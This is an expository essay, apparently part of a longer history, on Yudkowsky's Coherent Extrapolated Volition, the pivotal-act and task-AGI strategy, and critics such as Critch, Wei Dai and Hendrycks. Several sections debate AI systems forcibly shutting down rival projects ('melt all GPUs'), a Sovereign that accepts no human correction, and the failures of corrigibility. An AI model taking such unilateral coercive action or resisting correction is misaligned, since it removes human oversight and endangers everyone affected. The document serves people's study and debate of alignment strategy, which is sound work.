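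The same worry explains why he did not want an AI that simply granted each person's own extrapolated wish. Humanity could switch from a collective procedure to an individual one but could not switch back, so any mistake in the rules about how individuals affect each other would be permanent. He also thought that such an AI might mishandle infants, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, a goal that comes only from its parents and its genes.

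Before the AI acted irrevocably, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could switch the machine off but not steer it. Yudkowsky allowed them perhaps three attempts at a definition, and considered anyone who needed many more incompetent. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log<sub>2</sub> 3).

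A judge might reject a good outcome because it conflicts with their own morality. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might reject it because of interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky was sure that any good future would contain something that would horrify people now. The Arbital editors describe the same dilemma with their example of the Greeks, who look at the result and find no glorious deaths in it. If the Greeks look, they may override a better morality than their own, but if they refuse to look on principle, a programming error may kill them. The editors suggest telling the programmers only whether the judge approved. This reduces the programmers' temptation to tinker, but the judge may still reject a good outcome.

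Yudkowsky also wanted a goal that gave people no reason to fight over the first AI. He asked himself what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would reject his atheism and he would reject the Qur'an, but each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and extrapolate the volition of everyone on Earth. In an early response, *SIAI CV critique*, Bill Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was telling people to ignore the politics of AI design without telling them what to do instead. He thought the implied answer was that Yudkowsky's institute must build its AI first. Hibbard had found a real gap, because a fair goal gives cautious rivals less to fight about but does not stop a rival who wants the world for himself.

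Yudkowsky's warnings were mostly about distraction. The paper does not say how to build anything, and he feared that people would enjoy arguing about what CEV would choose while somebody else destroyed the world. He therefore announced a fee for speculating about its choices on the SL4 mailing list, payable to the institute, of $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### Whether wishes would converge

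Yudkowsky argued that extrapolation would settle many disputes by removing the factual mistakes, poor reasoning or unwanted impulses behind them. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, who hated each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, "coherent like the photons in a laser".

None of this resolves disagreements that would remain after people had corrected every mistake. The reply is that CEV does not need people to agree about much. The Arbital editors expect nearly everyone to want protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, and the AI does not need to settle disagreements about pizza toppings. If people did not agree even on that protection under some version of CEV, the editors would conclude that its designers had defined volition badly.

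Drawing that conclusion once is reasonable, but making a habit of it is dangerous, because designers who kept changing the definition until the answers looked sensible would be putting their own judgment back in. The editors concede that a definition that passed after a dozen attempts would probably have flaws that nobody could see. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and said that the AI should then fail rather than force an answer.

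Participants in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a discussion on LessWrong, asked what theorems about group choice imply for CEV. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One participant, Qiaochu Yuan, thought that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant. It assumes that individuals and the group all choose consistently under risk, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's preferences must then be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. This is more encouraging for CEV than Arrow's result, but the theorem does not supply the weights or a common scale for comparing different people's wishes. The scale from −10 to +10 in the island example implicitly supplied both.

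The order in which people learn things could also affect what they end up valuing. In the comments on *Many Individual CEVs Are Probably Quite Bad* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader gives the example of a man who dislikes beer. If he keeps drinking it, he will come to enjoy it and be glad he did, but if he never bothers, he won't miss it. He could endorse either outcome on reflection, and the reader suspects that good and evil may be acquired tastes of the same kind. Another reader replies that tastes depend on beliefs about what a thing will bring, so a person who properly absorbed every fact would end up with the same tastes whatever order they learned the facts in. He says he stopped liking his prescribed opioids once he understood what they were doing for him. His argument works better for opioids than for beer, where it is hard to say what the mistaken belief would be.

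Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2004, when he wrote that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and that a science fiction novel or a bird outside the programmers' window might determine which one resulted. He did not much mind, provided that every outcome was a good place to live. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks CEV would reveal a single true will of humanity. Yudkowsky's aim was more modest, and a critic of it would need to show that some reasonable starting point leads to a terrible outcome.

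### Who counts

People have asked why CEV should count only living humans and leave out animals, the dead or intelligent beings elsewhere. Arbital's main answer is that if humans ought to care about animals, then extrapolated humans will, and they can tell the AI to protect animals or even give them a vote. Including animals from the start would build in a decision that might be wrong, because nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. Future generations would likewise have to rely on the concern of people alive now.

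The editors notice that the same argument would let the AI's makers extrapolate only themselves, because if they ought to care about everyone else, their extrapolated wishes would already include that concern. The remaining reason to include everyone alive is political. Living people can oppose a project that ignores them, while animals and the dead cannot, so "everyone alive" is a simple boundary on which rivals might agree. Babies and uncontacted tribes cannot oppose the project either, but the editors include them because leaving them out would be unkind, offend their relatives and complicate the boundary.

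A commenter on the same page doubts that the boundary is so obvious, since someone could just as well propose weights based on present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed later. Equal weights would also take away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, which could cause the conflict the rule is meant to avoid. This objection is strong because it accepts the editors' purpose and argues that their rule does not serve it. And if the only case for equal weights is that they make a good bargain, it gives no reason to include people who have no bargaining power.

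Digital minds make it even harder to decide whose volition the AI should extrapolate. If it counted them, someone could make a trillion copies of himself beforehand and outvote the human race, as Wei Dai described in 2010. But counting only biological humans might exclude beings with all the moral claims that humans have.

### People who wish harm on others

Yudkowsky raised the possibility that only a fifth of humanity would care about kindness after extrapolation. The rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings inside it and torture them. The voters would lose nothing, and the victims would not exist yet. He called this a real possibility but would not write a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three out of every ten rights wrong. When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, said this made him uncomfortable, the only safeguard Yudkowsky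 could offer was the Last Judge.

An Arbital article later proposed a more elaborate check. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and predict the result. It would then extrapolate only the project's contributors and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject that result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's interests if they had the power. After a second rejection it would shut down. This would probably stop the torturers. It would also let contributors veto the result extrapolated from all of humanity, though Yudkowsky had insisted in 2004 that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anybody else.

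Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a danger that even a tiny minority could cause. The Arbital editors had suggested settling disagreements with a method that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who cannot decide between ethical theories. Each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would decide everything, although the parliament does not actually choose that way. This rule keeps a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else.

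Now suppose that a few delegates represent fanatics who sincerely want all heretics to suffer as much as possible. Everyone has to bargain as if a fanatic's vote might be the one drawn, so the other delegates will accept a lesser punishment for nearly everybody to avoid the risk of the greatest one. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. In his version, 1 per cent of people want Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If an empty future counts as 0 and Heaven as +1, the other 99 per cent can expect

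0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from a random draw. An empty future would be slightly better for them, so they would hand over everything in the universe in return for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky added that anyone who failed to notice this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

In a short summary of his work, Cederborg says that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade, and that successfully implementing this version of CEV would have been far worse than extinction. The decade must run from Bostrom's proposal, since Cederborg dates its use in CEV to 2016. Even seven years is a long time for such a flaw to go unnoticed on the main page about CEV. The episode supports Wei Dai's fear that a small team would overlook safety problems.

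Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any wish about a person, say Steve, unless the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. He believes that every AI built to do what a group wants is dangerous to individuals, because billions of others decide which wishes about Steve the AI adopts. His example does not prove this general claim, because the 2004 version had no random draw, and under its rules the strong opposition of 99 per cent would block the fanatics' punishment. But that version has no defence against a cruel majority, as Yudkowsky had admitted. Cederborg's rule would provide one by building a kind of individual right into the AI from the start. Yudkowsky had refused to do this because he might choose the wrong rights.

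All of this depends on how many people would still be cruel after extrapolation, a question LessWrong users have debated. Oliver Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin's CEV Is Probably Not That Bad* (2026) that nearly everyone, dictators included, would eventually want a world full of flourishing people. He thinks that dictators are cruel mostly to stay in power, and that a man who hated his enemies could torture a few thousand of them without spoiling the rest of the universe. In the comments he says he is more than 90 per cent confident about Putin. One reader replies that some people enjoy domination for its own sake, and that a wish to see sinners in Hell might outlast the belief in God that produced it. That reader expects a world under Putin's AI to be worse than extinction.

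A commenter on *Many Individual CEVs Are Probably Quite Bad* guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once nothing threatens them, and that the share might reach 10 per cent among those who win supreme power. Nobody in either discussion had a way to test these guesses. But Yudkowsky's calculation also uses 1 per cent as the share of fanatics, so even someone as optimistic about most individuals as Habryka has reason to care how the AI combines people's wishes.

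### Asking for what is right

Because humanity's extrapolated wishes might turn out badly, designers could instead tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom discussed this option alongside CEV in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It removes the need to decide whose wishes count, how much agreement is enough and how the extrapolation should model people growing up together. It would also protect the victims if humanity's extrapolated wishes were cruel. But there may be no moral facts for the AI to find, and if there are, acting on them might mean doing something that people would hate, such as replacing humanity with whatever arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure. Bostrom therefore also considered a compromise in which the AI follows humanity's CEV but chooses only among morally permissible actions.

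Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that CEV already covers moral truth. If some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, extrapolated people would hear it and be convinced. Arbital adds that a programmer has to give a machine a question it can compute, not just the word "right". In Arbital's theory, what is right for a speaker *is* what that person's extrapolated volition would favour. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it on reflection will reject this, and for that person CEV and moral rightness remain different goals. People are still proposing alternatives. *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists CEV among earlier attempts, along with their limitations.

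### Why CEV became a goal for later

Nobody has turned CEV into something a computer could run. Yudkowsky said in 2004 that writing it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and that designers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. He also worried that a sufficiently accurate model of a person might be conscious. Forbidding conscious models could limit the AI's accuracy or bias its answers. The AI would also first have to know which models were conscious, which is one of the moral questions CEV was supposed to help with.

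The Arbital editors later advised against CEV for any project's first attempt because it would send an AI on an open-ended mission with no operator. The goal also refers to itself, and even the phrase "know more" depends on human judgments about what counts as knowledge. Designers might first have to build an AI that could learn goals, use that ability to teach it to do what people mean, and only then explain CEV to it. The editors thought CEV could work as a first target only if it turned out simpler than it looks and researchers had a very long time to prepare. If human-level AI was 20 years away or less, they preferred to begin with a task AGI, a powerful system limited to bounded jobs.

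Rivals could then agree in advance to try CEV next. The editors compare them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the machine be programmed with the other's figure, and both would dislike the average, but they could agree to build a machine that weighs the evidence, most easily before anyone knows the answer.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope for either a CEV Sovereign or a corrigible AI. A CEV Sovereign would have to want exactly what people would want on reflection, since it would accept no human attempt to stop it. He thought human values were too complicated for anyone to write down or teach to a machine on the first try. A corrigible AI would not need to share those values, but accepting correction would interfere with almost any goal it had. He compared training for corrigibility to teaching a system all of arithmetic and then insisting that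 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer during training and abandon it on harder problems. He thought corrigibility slightly less hopeless than CEV, and warned that people who mix the two approaches can mislead themselves about how hard alignment is. He now asked that a first machine complete one decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

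## The pivotal act and the limited AI meant to perform it

In 2022 Yudkowsky still wanted a first machine to perform one decisive task. MIRI calls this task a pivotal act and the machine a task AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. The makers of a task AGI would need it to finish one job without causing a catastrophe and then wait for instructions, so they would not have to tell it what humanity ultimately wants.

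### A term that MIRI tried to protect

Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The editors call this a guarded definition because they expected people to stretch it. Once someone shows that a project would change little, its supporters are tempted to look for some way it might still be relevant. A researcher with a grant for AI safety could write about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work, then argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even if each of these effects is real, the paper would have only a small influence on an outcome with many other causes.

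The editors tested the definition on an AI confined to outputting proofs of preselected theorems, which a simple program would then check. Such a machine might greatly advance mathematics, but they did not count it as pivotal because every other AI project would carry on as before. They did count an AI that scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving the researchers a century of thinking time about every four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing other projects.

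Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a lethal one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would only be highly desirable. Arbital gives no threshold between the two, so hard cases require judgment. It lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as borderline, which is relevant to the halt MIRI now demands.

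A "pivotal event" was originally anything that decided the long-run future, for better or worse. According to Arbital, researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for actions that would secure a good outcome, and by late 2021 they used "pivotal" only for good events. One reader suspected that the Arbital page was describing conversations among half a dozen people in MIRI's office.

That reader was commenting on Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a LessWrong post that complains about loose use of the term. Raemon says that the term appeared on Arbital in 2015, that he only began hearing people discuss it in 2020, and that it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He thinks most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. Some used it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years. Many others, including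 several people in MIRI's circle, use it for the forcible shutdown of all rival AI projects, and most arguments about pivotal acts concern this narrower meaning.

### From a Sovereign to a task AGI

MIRI does not seem to have announced that it had stopped aiming to build a Sovereign first, so the change has to be dated from scattered evidence. Arbital described the pivotal act by 2015. The AI-written history posted under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cites page data that date Arbital's article on task AGI to 9 June 2015, though nobody in that discussion checked this. A commenter there remembered an intentional switch in about 2016 but was unsure of the year. He said the new plan was for a limited AI for science and engineering to stabilise the world, after which a team of researchers, probably running as software, would solve the full problem of Friendliness. By December 2017,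 MIRI's public fundraising appeal described the new order of events. The change therefore happened between 2015 and 2017, probably earlier in Yudkowsky's thinking than in the institute's official documents.

The reason for it is less clear. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that since August 2016 its senior staff had come to think AGI was nearer than they had believed. Less time would favour a simpler first machine, the kind the Arbital editors had advised building. But the idea of a pivotal act was already on Arbital before this reassessment, so the reassessment could have strengthened the case for it but not prompted it.

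In the fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards. Its staff started with the outcome they wanted, asked how it would most likely come about, and repeated the question until they arrived at something people could do immediately. The chain had eight steps:

1. Humanity eventually works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgment without hurry.
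3. Before the stable period, somebody ends the acute risk period, during which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Ending it takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. Those systems are aligned and have only the abilities the tasks require.
7. The project that builds them has a technical lead over its rivals and understands in detail how its systems solve problems.
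8. Well before this, leading researchers steer the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

MIRI postponed CEV to the second step. It thought that anyone who rushed to settle on one idea of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes, so it left that decision for a time when nobody would be in a rush.

The seventh step required a project with tight security, private research, and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. The project would also need what MIRI called trustworthy command. In the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up post, MIRI explained that this meant a command structure in which everyone understood the danger and non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

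The follow-up post also corrected two misreadings of "minimal aligned AGI." The first was that it meant an AGI built with a minimum of safety work. MIRI wanted developers to do as much safety work as they could and also to leave out every ability the job did not require, since each one added difficulty and new ways to fail. The second was that developers could achieve this by restricting a dangerous system's computing power. MIRI wanted a system that would never search for solutions its operators didn't want, and that would fail safely even if it turned out far more capable than they had planned.

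Others had taken the list for MIRI's own plan. The post says MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI" and was working on the eighth step, so that other developers could later choose safer designs. This supports Habryka's account of MIRI's intentions in the years around 2017, against the suggestion that MIRI still meant to build the decisive machine itself. A reader named Issa pointed out that MIRI had gone from a one-stage plan (build a Sovereign) to one with two or perhaps three stages, without explaining the first change.

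The eighth step did not happen. Developers went on to build their most capable systems by training large neural networks, which they still cannot explain in the way the seventh step requires.

### Why somebody would have to stop everyone else

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind the third step in September 2021, when he debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, in a chat channel that MIRI had set up. Yudkowsky expected that, even in the best case, the period when only a handful of groups had AGI would last between three months and two years. He thought those groups might all have the sense not to make it dangerously intelligent. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would make it intelligent enough to destroy the world.

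An example with invented numbers shows why the leading project's own caution would not be enough. Suppose six projects build AGI, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all six avoid it is about 26 per cent (0.8<sup>6</sup>). If the leader makes its own system perfectly safe but does nothing about the others, that chance rises only to about 33 per cent (0.8<sup>5</sup>), and it falls again as more projects catch up. On these assumptions, the leader can do far more good by stopping the other five than by perfecting its own system.

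From there, Yudkowsky argued that the first group or groups to have AGI must use it to do something that keeps the world from being destroyed after the period ends. If people could do this without AGI, they could do it now, and he knew of no way to. The AI must therefore be powerful, which makes it dangerous, so he thought the group should look for the least dangerous task that would still be enough. Arbital treats this search as the central question for any limited AI. Its examples of things that are easy to build and perfectly safe, but cannot perform a pivotal act, include Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

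Two of the premises are open to serious doubt. One is that a single careless project is enough to cause ruin. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the safe project could not protect people instead, for example by developing vaccines quickly, deterring hostile AIs or arranging compromises. The commenter argued that the safe project would start ahead and might grow faster than its rivals, but then noted that safety work takes time, so it might not stay ahead. The premise holds if attack is much easier than defence, but nobody has established that it will be.

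The other doubtful premise is that a deliberately limited AI would be strong enough to stop rivals who have no such limits. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, recalled in the discussion of Wei Dai's post that MIRI expected a large and sudden jump in ability. A leading project could then stay well ahead even if its AI was far less efficient than it might have been. The researcher Paul Christiano disagreed and expected more gradual progress. If he is right, several projects will have similar systems, and the one that limits its AI will lose the advantage it needs.

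### The least dangerous job that would be enough

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs", the processors on which companies train AI. He did not recommend it, because the machinery would have to work all over the open world, and getting an AI to handle the countless complications safely would be needlessly hard. He used the example to show roughly how powerful and how politically unacceptable a pivotal act had to be. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align an AI to perform but just as unacceptable politically. When the example outraged people, he could truthfully answer that he did not plan to do it.

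The drawback of this way of arguing is that nobody can assess an act its proponent keeps secret. Wei Dai implied in 2025 that he knew the real task, but he could not remember why Yudkowsky had kept it secret and so did not know whether he could discuss it. He thought it had much the same problems as melting GPUs.

The other standard example, the strawberry task, is harmless. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not at the molecular level. No one can do this with present technology, so an AI that succeeded would have roughly the engineering ability a pivotal act requires. People could judge the result without agreeing on any moral question. The difficulty is getting such a powerful system to make the strawberries and do nothing else of consequence. MIRI's researchers use the task to distinguish a limited kind of alignment from the much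 more demanding kind that CEV would need.

Ngo suggested that the first AGI instead be used to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the worst choices because it would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than engineering microscopic machines. He expected any solution that worked in practice to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects that its job did not involve.

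Ngo replied that research consists of solving intellectual problems, and that an AI might understand the world far better than people do while having much less drive to change it. He saw GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, because it could do various reasoning tasks without pursuing goals much. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it. He also doubted that anyone could separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. In his example, a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, whether or not its makers want that, and at best they can try to make it refuse.

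The comparison works well for closely related skills, but it is less obvious that proving theorems and manipulating people are related in the same way. Yudkowsky said that both draw on common patterns of problem-solving, but admitted he had not had much luck explaining those patterns to anyone. He conceded that if a theorem just beyond human reach would immediately save the world, a fairly shallow system might be able to prove it safely. No such theorem is known, and he thought asking an AI to help with alignment was a very different kind of request.

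Taylor remembered proposing a more modest goal at MIRI, that of using AI to make billions of dollars. Her colleagues said the goal had to be much bigger. They also rejected less ambitious kinds of nanotechnology because they believed only an aligned task AGI could do enough.

Yudkowsky generalized this pattern in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster: "There are no pivotal weak acts." *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, quotes the passage. A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous, but that would stop every other project from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky argued that people had failed to find one because there was no reason for one to exist. Preventing everyone else from building AGI takes great power, and an AI with that much power is not safe merely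 because it is limited. If a weak act were enough, people could presumably perform it already, without AI.

This is a strong challenge to anyone who claims to have a safe plan, but it is not a proof. An AI could be better than any human at some useful job and still be too limited to escape its operators, and Yudkowsky has not shown that every job in that range would be insufficient. People could also do things now that they choose not to do, such as agreeing to stop. They lack the will, and that can change without any AI.

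### Critch's objections to the intention

Critch accepted that no weak pivotal act exists, but concluded that no single actor should plan to save the world, since none could do so safely. He had made the main case two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), after hearing dozens of people argue that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. By force he meant violating property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to, which included hacking, destroying hardware, AI-written media campaigns and blackmail.

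Critch mainly argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. An organisation with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. They will distrust their neighbours, and other institutions will stop wanting to work with them. As the organisation grows, its members will know one another less well, and anyone who questions the plan will look like a possible defector. If the organisation eventually gets a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the organisation down or defend themselves.

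Critch also expected the plan to make rival companies race more recklessly, although it is supposed to protect the world from a reckless race. People change jobs and talk, so rivals would learn that somebody was prepared to invade their premises, and they might fear for their physical safety. They would also conclude that whoever finished first would control the future, so they would hurry and take more risks.

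Critch also found a gap in the argument for the plan. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he argued that this doesn't mean the first company to succeed must stop the others itself. Well before AGI, a company will probably develop surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Critch even agreed that humanity should have some way to disable computers in an emergency, in case an AI escaped or a country built one irresponsibly, but he objected to AI companies preparing it. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the philosophy.

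John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. People understand plagues, the research has produced frightening demonstrations, and no giant industry depends on it, yet in 2022 the world had not banned it. Wentworth could not see why demonstrations of AI would do better. Yudkowsky told Critch that his emergency system was obviously impossible in real life, and invited him to start with a ban on gain-of-function research, which should be far easier. Another reader made the same complaint, writing that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People think about acting alone because they are worried and most institutions are not, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way to persuade it.

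Wentworth also argued that Critch had listed only the drawbacks of a group acting alone, when he should have compared that with all the major governments acting together. Critch replied that Wentworth was still ignoring the preparation the act would need, and that no one could build an organisation capable of it without frightening other laboratories in the process. Wentworth saw the point but still believed that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for hostile reactions.

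Neither Critch nor Wentworth supported his estimate with evidence. Wentworth is right that Critch needed to make the comparison, but Wentworth's figure assumes that a task AGI would work, which MIRI's leaders had largely stopped believing by then. If a pivotal act has almost no chance of success, the harm done in the meantime by intending one matters much more. Critch's objection has therefore become stronger as MIRI has become more pessimistic about alignment.

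The writer Scott Alexander looked for a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to perform a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that well-meaning people who happened to have an AI that could stop all the others should use it. He argued that a norm to that effect need not speed up the race, because people who want power will seize it whatever the norm. He worried more that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. His norm would be hard to separate from the plan Critch criticised, since a team that expects to face the choice will start preparing for it.

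### A process shared by many institutions

Critch still wanted to change humanity's direction. In his second post he distinguished a pivotal *outcome* from a pivotal act and suggested that many actors could bring the outcome about through a "pivotal process". He imagined an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet became much more secure and a network of devices could disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and installed different parts under their own authority.

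He thought the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical because it would cause less alarm. Companies would also not need to hire people who were willing to break into other companies. He admitted that the process involved very hard coordination problems and did not predict that humanity would solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs", a variant of his usual example, to admit openly that any adequate measure would be alarming. One reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and detected a supposed rogue AI in China or Russia, or if it made a mistake. Another argued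 that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and constantly updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it.

These are good objections to the immune system, which Critch had offered as a simplified example without addressing whether it would be enough. They are weaker objections to the idea of sharing the work. A coercive system that many governments have debated and can inspect differs from one that a company has built in secret, even if both use the same devices. One commenter on Critch's first post described the choice as a trade-off between technical ability and political power, a framing Critch liked. Unlimited amounts of either would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan will need some of both.

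In a related dispute under Raemon's post, one participant wanted people to stop using the term. He said that it artificially divides actions into decisive and worthless ones and encourages people to dream up heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another. He expected most AI safety to come from similar measures, along with commercial incentives to make systems behave.

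Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the concept. He regarded AGI as a new kind of event, to which general rules about complex systems might not apply, and he thought humanity would die unless someone used a new technology to prevent AGI from spreading. He believed people avoided naming concrete acts because vague plans let them stay hopeful. Raemon did not mind others dropping the term, but he found the question it raises useful, since many plans that sound helpful do not end the acute risk period, even all together. The power station comparison also depends on engineers being able to learn from small failures, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny is possible with superintelligence.

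### What would happen the day after

The effects of a successful pivotal act might not last. Wei Dai argued that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everybody would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. A LessWrong reader had developed the same objection in 2022, arguing that every government would then regard the team as an enemy, so the AI would have to be able to defeat all their armed forces. The team would then have to govern the world itself or persuade existing governments to follow its instructions. The reader thought an AI that could do all this safely would be hardly easier to build than a complete Friendly AI, even though the whole reason for building a task AGI instead was that it should be easier.

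Wentworth accepted the first part and replied that melting the GPUs once would therefore not be a pivotal act, because something would still have to keep people from building more. He suggested that an AI might do this without defeating anyone, by winning people over with propaganda or leaving behind some lasting obstacle to new chips, though he did not claim that either idea was realistic. The reader answered that people would get around an obstacle, and that controlling the world by propaganda was just another way of ruling it.

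The definition excludes any act whose effects don't last, so such acts can't count against the concept. But this makes the plan harder to carry out, because fewer acts qualify and those that remain are more demanding. If only permanent supervision of the whole world qualifies, the limited AI has to do much of the work that made a Sovereign so hard to build.

Wei Dai thought that most of his objections to building a Sovereign also applied to the limited plan. He argued that a task AGI would still depend on unsettled philosophy, including decision theory, and he could not imagine a sane and moral way to decide how to govern the result while moving quickly and in secret. He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for either kind of AI had fallen far short of working, because if they had *almost* worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

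His main opponent in that exchange agreed that concentrated power and public distrust were very serious concerns, but thought he might still tell a team with a real solution to go ahead, depending on the situation. He considered a task AGI a bad plan because it was extremely difficult, but saw no reason to rule it out if a design somehow survived comprehensive scrutiny. Wei Dai doubted that a small, secretive project could ever get such scrutiny.

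Defenders have also tried to say how much delay is enough. One commenter under Raemon's post said that a six-year delay would count if it came with a second plan that could produce a lasting success within those six years. He preferred acts that would let people wait as long as necessary, since research often takes longer than anyone expects. Another commenter imagined delaying AGI for ten years and solving alignment in that time, reasoning that the problem would be much easier once researchers knew what AGI looked like. Raemon had found that people who spoke of a few years' delay usually had no second plan and seemed surprised to learn they needed one.

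The time might also run out for reasons unrelated to competitors. Thomas Cederborg, the critic of CEV's bargaining rule, calls this internal time pressure. In one of his scenarios, the UN Security Council authorises a limited AI that permanently shuts down every rival project and lets a worldwide electorate choose humanity's long-term goal. Pressures within this arrangement force people to choose quickly. All the candidate goals are good except one, which has an unnoticed flaw that would cause humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations if that goal won.

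Wentworth objected that an act which does not gain ample time is not a pivotal act. Another reader pointed to Arbital's own example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who might fail at their task. That example shows that Cederborg used the term correctly. His scenario shows that getting from the third step of MIRI's chain to the second requires not only defeating rival projects but also that the people in charge be able to resist deciding too soon. It does not show that the act would be a mistake, because without it everyone in the scenario would almost certainly have died.

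### Rivals who would strike first

All these scenarios assume that the project gets as far as performing its act. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, argued that powerful states would sabotage a rival's bid for control through AI before it succeeded, using cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on its data centres. The three named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it knows the other can sabotage it.

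A project preparing a pivotal act would look exactly like such a bid. Its leaders might sincerely intend to end the acute risk period and then give up their power, but a foreign government could not verify this and would be unwise to rely on it. The argument applies Critch's point about fear to states as well as companies, and states have far better means of acting on that fear.

MIRI wanted its ideal project to have strong security and keep its research private, which could protect a pivotal act from sabotage by rivals who didn't know about it. But a project that needs enormous amounts of computing hardware is hard to hide, and if a rival discovered it late, the secrecy would itself look like proof of hostile intent. A defender of the pivotal act could make a better argument, that deterrence does not remove the original danger. Deterrence works against large, visible projects whose owners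 have something to lose. Yudkowsky argued that hardware and algorithms keep improving, so ever smaller groups become able to build a lethal AI, and some of them would not respond to threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine deterrence with controls on AI chips and the weights of powerful models, to keep both away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Those controls would have to hold for as long as alignment remained unsolved.

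## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted or copied

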